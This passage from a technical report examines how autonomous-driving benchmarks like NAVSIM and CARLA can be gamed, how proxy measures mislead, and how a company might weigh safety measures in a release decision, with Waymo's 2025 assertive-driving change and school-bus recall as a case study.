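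$$NC \times DAC \times DDC \times TL \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,LK + 2\,C + 2\,EC}{16}$$

A car stopped in the middle of its lane passes all the new checks, so its score rises from 7/12 (0.58) to 11/16 (0.69). Adding checks makes it harder to score well by driving badly, but each check that a stopped car passes automatically also makes progress count for less of the score.

*Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) describes two further features of the second version. First, the tested car automatically passes any check that the human driver failed in the same scene. This prevents a faulty label or an unavoidable violation from unfairly lowering the score, but it can also hide a much worse violation by the tested car. Second, the benchmark also scores the car in follow-up scenes generated in advance, giving more weight to those that start closer to where the car's first plan ended. It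 then multiplies the first-stage score by the follow-up score, so a car that scored 0.69 in both would have a combined score of about 0.48.

### Stopping early in CARLA

CARLA's driving score multiplies the percentage of the route a car completes by a penalty factor for each infraction. *TransFuser* (2022) lists the factors as 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for a vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route but hits two vehicles scores 100% × 0.60 × 0.60 = 36%.

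Each extra kilometre adds the same amount of route completion, while each collision takes off 40% of whatever the car has earned so far. On a long route, a car that collides regularly can therefore lose points by continuing. Suppose it hits one vehicle per kilometre on a 10-kilometre route. If it stops after *d* kilometres, it scores

$$S(d) = 100 \times \frac{d}{10} \times 0.6^{d}$$

| Distance driven | Route completed | Penalty | Driving score |
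|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 10% | 0.60 | 6.0% |
| 2 km | 20% | 0.36 | 7.2% |
| 3 km | 30% | 0.22 | 6.5% |
| 5 km | 50% | 0.08 | 3.9% |
| 10 km | 100% | 0.006 | 0.6% |

The best stopping point is 1/ln(1/0.6), or about 1.96 kilometres. A car that stops there scores 12 times as much as one that finishes, although both collide equally often per kilometre. Stopping early still scores higher if the collisions happen at random, rather than evenly spaced, at the same average rate. The best stopping point is then 2.5 kilometres, with an average score of 9.2% against 1.8% for finishing.

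Stopping early raises the score only for cars that drive badly on long routes. In this example, a car that averaged one collision over the 10 kilometres would score highest by finishing the route.

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, found this flaw in version 2.0 of the CARLA leaderboard, a public ranking of driving policies. Its validation routes average 12.4 kilometres, and each has around 100 difficult situations. They calculated that their policy should stop after 1.18 kilometres, and in practice they stopped it after 1.5. Its driving score rose from 0.96 to 5.10, while its route completion fell from 69% to 11%. When they left the test town out of the training data, stopping early still raised the score from 1.08 to 3.73.

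The winner of the 2024 CARLA challenge's sensor track also stopped on purpose. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CarLLaVA*, report a score of 6.87 with 18% of the route completed. Their car halted once it had driven 2.1 kilometres and its steering was nearly straight, so that it would not stop in a junction where other vehicles might crash into it. They tried four distances:

| Stopping distance | Driving score |
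|---|---|
| 1.3 km | 3.93 |
| 1.8 km | 4.49 |
| 2.1 km | 6.87 |
| 2.4 km | 6.35 |

Renz and colleagues conclude that the stopping distance strongly affects the score, but much of the jump in score between 1.8 and 2.1 kilometres may be chance. In the worked example, the curve is almost flat between those distances, and the score is 7.2% at both. When the researchers submitted the same policy three times with the 2.1-kilometre limit, it scored 5.5, 6.8 and 5.3.

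Both teams described the tactic openly. Zimmerlin and colleagues argue that every good entry must have stopped early in some way, since none completed more than 18.1% of the route. That is plausible, but a car that gets stuck also completes little of the route, so the percentage alone does not show that its designers chose to stop it.

A proposed correction multiplies route completion by the average penalty per kilometre instead of the total penalty. In the worked example, the car would then score 60% if it finished the route and 12% if it stopped after two kilometres. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses this corrected score on long routes.

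According to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), CARLA has since changed its formula in version 2.1 of the leaderboard, with a new infraction penalty that strongly encourages cars to finish. Collisions still reduce the score, both through the penalty and because they often block the road or use up the time allowed. Scores from versions 2.0 and 2.1 are not directly comparable.

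Shorter routes also remove most of the incentive to stop early. Bench2Drive, another benchmark that runs in CARLA, has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one difficult situation. A car that finishes after hitting one vehicle scores 60%, while one that stops halfway to avoid the risk scores 50%. Bench2Drive also reports a success rate, the share of routes with a perfect score, so a route where the car stops early does not count as a success.

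### Whether a short test predicts a longer drive

In an open-loop test, the policy's plan does not affect what it sees next. In a closed-loop test, the car acts on its plans and has to deal with the results. The two can rank policies in opposite orders, as Karnchanachari and colleagues found:

| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
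| UrbanDriver, trained to imitate people | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Simple rule-based planner | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

nuPlan's open-loop score measures how closely a plan matches the human driver's path. UrbanDriver is good at that, but once its own small errors take it into unfamiliar situations, it copes less well. The rule-based planner may have an unfair advantage in reactive traffic, because the simulated drivers follow nearly the same rules, but it also came out ahead in replayed traffic.

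The PDM score is a compromise, since it simulates the outcome of a plan without giving the policy any feedback. To check how well it predicts closed-loop results, the *NAVSIM* paper compared scores for 151 planners on 396 scenes. The PDM score correlated better with nuPlan's 15-second closed-loop score than nuPlan's open-loop score did, both overall and within each of five types of planner. The correlation was stronger when the closed-loop drives lasted only four seconds.

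This is good evidence that the PDM score is a better guide than distance from a human path, but not that the PDM score or the closed-loop score captures the harm of needless braking. Both scores exclude the same rear-end crashes, so they would agree even if a planner caused many of them. *NAVSIM* warns that a high PDM score does not guarantee a high closed-loop score, and recommends also testing in CARLA.

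In *VaViM and VaVAM*, Bartoccioni, Ramzi and colleagues (2025) trained three driving models on top of video models with 185 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Larger models and more training data improved results in open-loop tests but did not consistently improve safety in closed-loop tests. They attribute this to a conflict between following a trajectory and adapting to what happens. Plotting each model's collision rate against its progress helps when comparing such models, because a model can lower its collision rate by driving better or simply by moving less.

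A 2026 study by Yiru Wang and colleagues correlated results on two benchmarks, NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. Zhu and colleagues cite it among the work that has exposed differences between open-loop and closed-loop performance.

### What a higher score can hide

Developers now train policies on benchmark scores or use the scores to choose between plans, which creates the conditions for Goodhart's law. Zhu and colleagues, at the University of North Texas and Toyota InfoTech Labs, compared seven pairs of policies, each with one version from before optimisation and one from after. The optimised version had a higher PDM score in every pair, by 0.001 to 0.108. They then looked for changes in behaviour that the score had missed, examining how the simulator carries out a plan, what it measures, how it converts measurements into marks and how it combines the marks.

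The researchers first tested whether the score drops when a car drives on the wrong side of the road. They built 42 pairs of plans across 37 scenes. In each pair, one plan followed the route and the other kept the same speeds but was shifted sideways into an oncoming lane. Both plans passed the collision and road-departure gates, with nearly equal progress and identical marks for time-to-collision and comfort. The shifted plans travelled an average of 8.8 metres against traffic, yet the average scores differed by only 0.00002, because the original PDM score gives driving direction no weight. When the researchers made direction a gate, as in NAVSIM's second version, the shifted plans scored 0.80 lower.

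The test proves that the score does not account for direction, but there is only weaker evidence that optimised policies exploit this. After training, the PDM score of the smaller version of a policy called ReCogDrive rose from 0.863 to 0.905, while its direction mark fell slightly, from 0.980 to 0.967.

Comfort is part of the PDM score but hardly affects it. Only 410 of 291,504 evaluations (0.14%) failed the comfort check. One of the check's six parts can never fail, because the simulation always records the car's sideways acceleration as zero. Nearly every policy, including the stationary car, gets both of the comfort points, which count for two of the 12 available.

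A pass-or-fail mark also hides changes within the limits. On nuPlan, training raised the score of a policy called Plan-R1 from 0.810 to 0.877 in reactive traffic, but its average peak jerk along the direction of travel also rose by 24%, from 0.85 to 1.05 m/s³. Passengers might not mind, because that is well below the 2.5 m/s³ that the cruise control standard allows at higher speeds. However, the score would not have revealed a larger increase until it crossed the limit.

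A car's progress mark can rise even when its plans cover less distance. After training, the progress mark of a policy called NoRD rose by 0.091, although its plans became slower and 0.66 metres shorter on average. A plan that fails a gate scores zero for progress, and NoRD passed the gates in 92% of scenes after training, up from 82%. In the scenes it passed, its progress mark stayed at 0.85, so the overall mark rose because more of its plans were safe enough to pass.

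The way the simulator executes a plan can also hide changes in the plan. In NAVSIM, a controller steers a simulated vehicle along the plan and smooths out some of the plan's roughness. After training, the average peak acceleration rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s² in the smaller ReCogDrive model's plans, but only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s² in the simulated driving.

To see how much the gains depended on that controller, Zhu and colleagues ran five of the pairs in closed-loop simulation, on 288 scenes with replayed traffic. The policies made a new plan every half second for four seconds. In one version, the usual controller tracked each plan. In the other, called playback, the program simply placed the car where the plan said it would be half a second later. These are the changes in PDM score from the original to the optimised policy:

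| Policy | With tracking | With playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive, larger | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | +0.186 | +0.156 |
| TOAD | +0.073 | +0.093 |

For three of the five, optimisation helped under one method and hurt under the other. After training, the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road fell from 66 to 27 with tracking but rose from 26 to 111 with playback.

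Qwen-Drive also looked more cautious in its plans than in its driving. In an earlier set of playback tests, 83% of the trained policy's plans included slowing down after the first half second, but the next plan usually replaced the slowdown with a higher speed. In one scene the car went from 11 to 38 mph in four seconds and left the road. An open-loop test scores each plan as if the car will follow it to the end, so it counts slowdowns that never happen.

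These reversals show that a gain in score depends on both the policy and its controller, and may disappear if a company changes the controller. They do not show that the optimised policies would be worse on a real road. A real car also has a controller that smooths its motion, so tracking is the more realistic of the two methods. The researchers had also picked scenes in which another planner had failed, and the replayed traffic could not respond.

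NAVSIM's second version catches some of what the first misses. In its full two-stage test, training produced no clear gain for Qwen-Drive or for either version of ReCogDrive. In the original scenes, the smaller ReCogDrive's score for consistency between successive plans fell from 0.76 to 0.33.

NoRD did better, and its combined score rose from 0.18 to 0.26. It improved under both tracking and playback, and on most of the other measures, including driving direction, lane keeping and smoothness. It had more room to improve, since it started with a PDM score of 0.74 while most of the others started above 0.86. NoRD must choose from a fixed set of trajectories taken from human driving, which may have kept it from learning strange ones, although Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

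## Choosing a set of measures and deciding on a release

Before a company decides whether to put a new version of its driving software in every car, it should compare that version with the current one as well as with human drivers. The new version could be much safer than human drivers and still be worse than the one it replaces. The fairest test is to assign the two versions at random to cars that work the same streets over the same period. Before seeing any results, the company should write down what it will measure, which results would block the release and how much weight it will give each harm.

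It can then work down a list that starts with the most serious harm:

| Measure and unit | Source of data | How to game it | What would reveal that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with an injury or airbag deployment, per million miles | Crash reports, police and hospital records | Drive more on quiet streets, or with empty cars | A benchmark weighted by area; a separate rate for occupied cars |
| Struck-from-behind crashes that gentler braking would have avoided, per million miles | The car's video, speeds and predicted paths | Blame the driver behind | All struck-from-behind crashes, whatever the cause |
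| Hard braking without a hazard, per thousand miles | Deceleration logs and reviewed video | Brake just below the threshold, or cap deceleration | The full range of decelerations; collisions with whatever was ahead |
| Stops of two minutes or more in a traffic lane, number and minutes per thousand miles | Location logs, bus and ambulance records | Creep forward before two minutes are up | Total time spent below walking pace |
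| Progress, as time from request to arrival compared with a human-driven trip | Trip records | Refuse slow trips, or take risks to save time | Cancelled trips; traffic violations |
| Occupant injuries without a crash, per million occupied miles | Rider surveys, workplace injury logs | Make injuries hard to report | Hard stops; calls to a random sample of riders |
| Comfort, as the share of driving time outside limits on acceleration and jerk | Motion sensors | Stand still | Progress |
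| Traffic violations, per encounter with the rule | Police citations, school-bus cameras, the car's video | Count only citations | A random audit of video |

Many of the entries in the last column are other measures on the list, so if a company games one measure, another will usually show it. The rest need an outside check, such as the video audit.

Two of the measures require reviewers to judge whether a hard stop was a response to a real hazard and whether gentler braking would have prevented a rear-end crash. The reviewers should not know which version was driving, because people who expect an improvement are more likely to see one.

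The last row covers too little caution, because a company could reduce delays by letting its cars take more risks. Violations should be divided by the number of encounters in which they could occur. Two illegal passes in 100 encounters with stopped school buses are far worse than two in 10,000, but a rate per mile would not show the difference.

### Reading the measures side by side

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* shows what separate reporting can add. In self-play, a policy learns by driving among copies of itself. The researchers compared a policy trained only this way with policies that also had to stay close to a small sample of human driving, then tested them on 10,000 scenes with replayed traffic:

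| | Self-play only | With three hours of human driving |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| All collisions | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| Leaves the road | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Route progress | 100% | 100% |

At-fault collisions fell by about 70%. The share of them with a delta-v above 15 mph, where serious injury becomes much more likely, also fell, from 23.3% to 2.0%. Together, these drops cut the number of severe collisions from about 50 to about one.

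The policy with human data did worse on two other measures. It left the road twice as often, and the collisions that were not its fault rose from 0.6% to 1.0% of scenes. The rise in collisions may be chance, or replayed vehicles may have run into the car because it was slower. The average episode lengthened from 38 to 64 steps, or from 3.8 to 6.4 seconds. Route progress could not show this difference because both policies reached their destinations. The slower driving was an improvement here, since the policy trained only by self-play drove much faster than people do.

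Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort by Construction*, found that some policies avoid collisions through braking and swerving that no passenger would accept. They trained policies with no limits on the car's motion, with limits set at the extremes of human driving, and with limits for normal driving. These are the results for their best method of enforcing the limits:

| Limits on motion | Reaches its goal | Collides |
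|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 0.5% |
| Aggressive human driving | 96.9% | 1.7% |
| Normal human driving | 92.7% | 2.3% |

The policy without limits had the lowest collision rate, but it exceeded even the aggressive limits on more than a quarter of its steps. Rothenhäusler and colleagues consider the effect of enforcing those limits small, because the car reaches its goal only about two percentage points less often. But enforcing them more than tripled collisions, which means the original low rate depended heavily on manoeuvres outside the range of human driving. Comfort limits are useful for judging ordinary driving, but a car should not be held to them in an emergency.

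The comfort figures count only the time steps in which a car is driving. Suppose a car in a nine-second test reaches its goal after four seconds and exceeds the comfort limits for one of them. It exceeded the limits for 25% of its driving time but only 11% of the test, so dividing by the length of the test would make its ride look smoother because it finished early.

### Four ways to combine the measures

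A weighted sum multiplies each harm *x* by a weight *w* and adds the results:

$$H = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

A company can combine the measures into a weighted sum, which always gives an answer. To choose the weights, the company must state how much delay it would accept to prevent an injury. But a good result on one measure can hide a failure on another. In the PDM score, for example, a stationary car's good marks for comfort and time-to-collision hide its lack of progress. People also disagree about what the weights should be.

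Requiring a version to meet a minimum threshold on every measure, as Koopman recommends, avoids this. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) says that thresholds also reduce the incentive to push any one measure to an extreme. But a threshold treats a version that barely passes the same as one that passes easily, and it can become a target itself. Manheim gives the example of airlines, which responded to a limit on crews' working hours by scheduling crews as close to the limit as they could.

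Ranked rules, or a "rulebook", put the measures in order of priority. Under a strict ranking, the second rule matters only when two versions tie on the first. This prevents safety from being traded for convenience, but it is too rigid. If avoiding collisions comes first and progress second, a parked car with no collisions ranks above any version that has some, however much progress that version makes.

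Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, describe a softer ranking. Most of them work at Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company owned by Daimler Truck. Their software plans each movement by minimising penalties for breaking rules in four tiers: safety, traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency. If *s* is the size of a violation and *ρ* the weight of its tier, the penalty is

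$$\rho s^2$$

The weights run from 100 million down to 1, so the car nearly always gives up efficiency before safety, but a large efficiency violation can still outweigh a tiny safety violation. Violations are squared, so a safety violation of 0.001 adds a penalty of 100 million × 0.000001 = 100, the same as an efficiency violation of 10. This allows the car to get moving, but it also means that very small safety violations add little penalty.

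Their results show how averaging across rules can hide losses on individual ones. Across 16 safety and traffic rules in 150 simulated scenes, the software complied almost exactly as often as the recorded human drivers, with an average difference of 0.04 percentage points. But its compliance was 2.3 points lower than the drivers' on the speed limit, and 2.1 and 2.9 points lower on two rules about staying on drivable ground. Small gains on the other 13 rules, averaging about half a point, offset those losses in the overall average.

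The compliance score can also mislead because it is the share of all steps without a violation, including steps where the rule does not apply. If the stop-sign rule applies on 1% of steps and a car breaks it every time, the car still scores 99%. Hajieghrary and colleagues point out that this matters little when comparing two policies on the same scenes, but the score is useless as an absolute measure of safety.

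Plotting each version's safety against its progress requires no weights. Developers can reject any version that is worse than another on both measures. But they cannot use the plot to decide between a safer version and a faster one, and its two axes leave out most of the measures in the table.

I would not rely on any one of these.

Evaluators can first use thresholds to reject unacceptable versions, then plot the remaining ones to compare their trade-offs. If the decision is close, they can vary the weights in a weighted sum to see how much the result depends on them.

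### Measures that give early warning

Serious crashes are too rare to settle most release decisions. Suppose the current version has *r*₁ = 0.8 injury crashes per million miles and the new one has *r*₂ = 0.6. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% standard, each version has to drive about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(r_1 + r_2)}{(r_1 - r_2)^2} \approx 274 \text{ million miles}$$

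Waymo's driverless cars had driven roughly that far in total by June 2026. Companies therefore look for events that happen more often than crashes and help predict them.

The best known of these measures is time-to-collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. It misses some obvious dangers. When one car follows 12 metres behind another and both are travelling at 30 mph, the gap is not closing, so the time-to-collision is infinite. Yet if the front car brakes at 8 m/s², a following driver with an ordinary reaction time will hit it. After one second of braking, the time-to-collision has dropped to one second, which is too late to warn the driver.

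Other measures make different assumptions, and they often disagree. The NHTSA-funded study *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (Singh, Weng and colleagues, 2023) compared 33 measures of how safely one vehicle follows another. Pairs of measures averaged 0.65 on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). A company that tried several measures could probably find one that favoured its new software.

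Fractional collisions come closer to measuring harm. Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues (2025) developed the method at the self-driving company Nuro and describe it in *Fractional Collisions*. For a conflict between two road users, they identify who started it and when the other could first have noticed. They then simulate many possible human responses, with different reaction times and braking, and calculate the delta-v of any resulting crash. If 20% of the responses end in an injury crash, 30% in a crash with only damage and 50% in no crash, the conflict counts as half a collision.

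The method can estimate the risk of a needless stop that hurt nobody. In one simulated case, Nuro's car turned right into a gap in traffic, entered the lane and then stopped for no reason. The model estimated an 8.5% chance that the driver behind would have an injury crash. In simulations based on a quarter of a million miles of recorded driving, the software started six such conflicts with a risk of collision. Their estimated risks added up to 0.4 injury crashes and 1.7 damage-only crashes, over a distance in which no real collision was likely.

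To validate the method, Roy-Singh and colleagues applied it to 17 real collisions and 65 near-collisions from cars fitted with recording equipment. It predicted 17.15 collisions, within 1% of the true number. This result makes the method look more accurate than it is, because the total depends on the mix of cases. The method assigned an average of 0.74 collisions to each real collision and 0.07 to each near-collision. The database they drew on had 33 collisions and 497 near-collisions of the relevant kinds. With the same averages, the method would have predicted about 59 collisions there. In a second set, taken from dashboard cameras and made up mostly of collisions, it predicted 79 collisions when there were 131.

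The first check also left out cases where another vehicle rear-ended the recording car, so it is weak evidence about the crashes that needless braking is most likely to cause. Fractional collisions are still useful for finding and ranking problems, but they are a proxy and only as good as the model of how people react.

UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles, calls for companies to track a broader set of measures, known as safety performance indicators, each tied to a claim in the safety case. Some count near misses or traffic violations. Others check an assumption, such as how often a sensor fails or how often a backup system works when needed. Waymo's confirmation checks at dark traffic signals depended on operators answering quickly, so a suitable indicator would have been the share of requests answered within ten seconds. But that share might have stayed high until the day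 of the San Francisco power cut.

Each measure needs to be tested by checking whether versions or places that do worse on it later have more crashes of the kind it is meant to predict. The test needs to be repeated, because this relationship can stop holding once engineers start to optimise the measure.

### Held-back measures and renewed checks

One protection is to judge the finished software on something its engineers did not optimise. Manheim suggests keeping some measures secret, choosing some weights only after the work is done, and adding human judgement. However, people distrust rules they cannot see, and secrecy becomes less effective as engineers work out what the evaluators reward. The driving test offers a compromise, because candidates can read the marking guide but do not choose the route. A company could likewise publish its measures but not the streets, the simulated scenes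 or the trips that examiners will rate.

The company also needs to recheck its proxies after each round of optimisation. Suppose that before an update, one in every 250 needless hard stops led to a rear-end crash. After the update, the cars record half as many of these stops but have just as many of these crashes, so the ratio is now one in 125. The cars may be braking just below the threshold for a hard stop. The number of hard stops no longer tracks crash risk as it did, so the company needs a new threshold or a different measure.

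Evaluators should also check that each simulated test exposed the car to the intended hazard. In *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026), Rong, Wang and colleagues give the example of a left turn across an oncoming vehicle. A cautious car may arrive after the other vehicle has gone and pass the test without facing the hazard. If a car fails 6 of 100 tests but meets the hazard in only 60, its failure rate against the hazard is 10%, not 6%.

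Rong and colleagues built a program that adjusts the other vehicles during the test so that the planned encounter still happens. With two simple driving policies, it succeeded in all three attempts at each of six kinds of encounter. A scripted method succeeded in one to three of the three attempts, depending on the encounter.

### A release decision with invented numbers

Suppose a company runs its current software, version A, and a new version B for 10 million miles each:

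| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| All collisions | 100 | 80 |
| Collisions with an injury | 8 | 6 |
| Struck from behind after needless braking | 4 | 12 |
| Needless hard stops | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Stops of two minutes or more in a traffic lane | 200 | 500 |
| Extra delay to passengers, in hours | 0 | 10,000 |

The first row includes the second and third. The figures for needless stops are estimates from samples. Version A braked hard 5,000 times, and reviewers judged 100 of a random 500 to be needless, which gives a plausible range of about 825 to 1,175 needless stops.

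A headline would report that B has 20% fewer collisions. To compare total harm, let a collision without injury count as 1, a needless hard stop as 0.01, a long stop in a lane as 0.05 and an hour of delay as 0.005. The weight for hard stops covers only discomfort and injuries inside the car, since the collisions are already in the total. If an injury crash counts as *w*, the totals are

$$H_A = 92 + 10 + 10 + 8w = 112 + 8w$$

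$$H_B = 74 + 30 + 25 + 50 + 6w = 179 + 6w$$

B does less harm only if *w* is above 33.5. The last column below shows roughly how likely B is to be the better version once chance in the crash counts is taken into account:

| An injury crash counts as | Harm from A | Harm from B | Chance that B is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minor collisions | 272 | 299 | 36% |
| 50 minor collisions | 512 | 479 | 57% |
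| 100 minor collisions | 912 | 779 | 64% |

Raising the weight on injury crashes changes the result but adds little confidence, because the result then depends almost entirely on the difference between eight injury crashes and six. If the two versions were equally safe, B would have had six or fewer of the 14 injury crashes about 40% of the time. The increases in needless braking and long stops are far too large to be due to chance.

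The other methods also disagree about which version to release. If the company had set limits of 1,500 needless hard stops and 300 long stops, B would fail both. In a strict ranking with injuries first, B would win. But if differences that chance could explain count as ties, the versions tie on injuries and then on total collisions, where B's advantage could also be due to chance (about 8%). The next measure is needless braking, where A wins. On a plot, B looks safer but slower, so neither version is better on both axes.

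In the third row of the results, which excludes crashes that followed needless braking, A had 96 collisions and B had 68. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. B is probably better at avoiding collisions in general but has a separate fault that makes it brake needlessly. The company should delay B's release, fix that fault and test B again. If the fix brought the crashes that follow needless braking down to A's level and changed nothing else, B would have about 72 collisions.

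Holding back the release would be the wrong decision if the safety gain were larger and clearer. Suppose B had one injury crash instead of six, with the same total of 80 collisions. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, and B would do less harm at any *w* above about 10. Delaying the release to spare people needless stops would then lead to more injuries.

### Waymo's more assertive driving

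Waymo made the opposite change in 2025. Its cars were known for being extremely polite, and the company set out to make them "confidently assertive" (Bindley, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, 2025). Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that overly passive cars become disruptive and that the change was necessary for the service to grow in San Francisco. He said, for example, that when a delivery truck blocks the lane, Waymo's cars now cross the double yellow line to get around it, as a human driver would.

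Waymo's cars now seem to make better progress through traffic. One regular rider had avoided taking them downtown after getting stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car, and now finds that they manoeuvre as well as an Uber driver. But that is one person's experience, and Waymo has not published figures on delays or blocked lanes before and after the change.

People also reported worse behaviour. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025. Others described a lane change without a signal and a car that accelerated as soon as a pedestrian had passed in front of it. Ludwick would not discuss specific incidents. NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) attributed abrupt lane changes and illegal U-turns to the new programming. That claim goes further than anything Bindley quotes Ludwick as confirming.

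The most serious violations involved school buses. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo drove around a stopped bus. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought there were likely to be other incidents. Austin's school district soon documented 19 and asked Waymo to stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times. Topka, the director of NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it would comply.

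Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles that December. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) states that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus could set off again before its lights went off or its stop arm folded in. The recall covers software from the 20 August 2025 release up to the 5 November release, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. The defect therefore appeared around the time people began to notice more assertive driving. This timing is consistent with assertiveness having caused the defect, but equally consistent with an unrelated error in the August release.

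The problem continued after the fix. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026 and has not determined their cause. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA began to review in November 2026 whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car.

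Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus citations since March, as St-Pierre reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). This is encouraging, but not every violation leads to a citation, and schools close for the summer. The number of stopped buses the cars met, and how often they waited properly, would be much better evidence.

A collision rate would not have shown these illegal school bus passes. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. When Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer said that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers do (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Cars can have a low crash rate and still pass stopped buses illegally, because a car may pass many of them before a child happens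 to step out.

Crash rates show no sign that assertive driving made the cars more dangerous overall. Around the time of the recall, Waymo reported 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 91% fewer with serious injuries, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. By June 2026 the figures were 82% and 95%. These are running totals, so if the 80% covered roughly the first 100 million miles, the reduction over the next 171 million would be about 83%. But Waymo also expanded in different cities during that time and introduced the new behaviour gradually through a series of updates, so the comparison can rule out a large increase in injury crashes but not a small one.

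Several later problems have no established connection with the change:

| Event | When | Link to assertive driving |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing a double yellow line to pass a stopped truck | Reported December 2025 | Waymo intended it |
| Illegal U-turn in San Bruno | September 2025 | Suspected; Waymo would not comment |
| Passing stopped school buses | Software from August 2025 | Close in time; cause not established |
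| Child struck near a school | January 2026 | None stated |
| Driving into standing water | Recall in 2026 | None stated |
| Entering closed freeway construction zones | Recall in 2026 | None stated |

NHTSA's documents on the events involving the child, the standing water and the construction zones describe what the cars did but don't attribute it to a more assertive policy. The events came after the change in policy, but the timing alone doesn't show that the change caused them.

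Under the full set of measures, shorter trips and fewer blocked lanes would have counted in favour of the change. The school-bus violations would have been a reason to block the August release if Waymo had tested for them. The company could have kept the manoeuvre around delivery trucks and held back whatever made the cars pull away from school buses too early.

The change also did not make the cars assertive everywhere. Ten days after Waymo filed the recall for cars that set off too soon, cars in the same fleet blocked streets in San Francisco because they waited too long at dark traffic signals. A release test therefore has to examine how cautious the cars are in each kind of situation.
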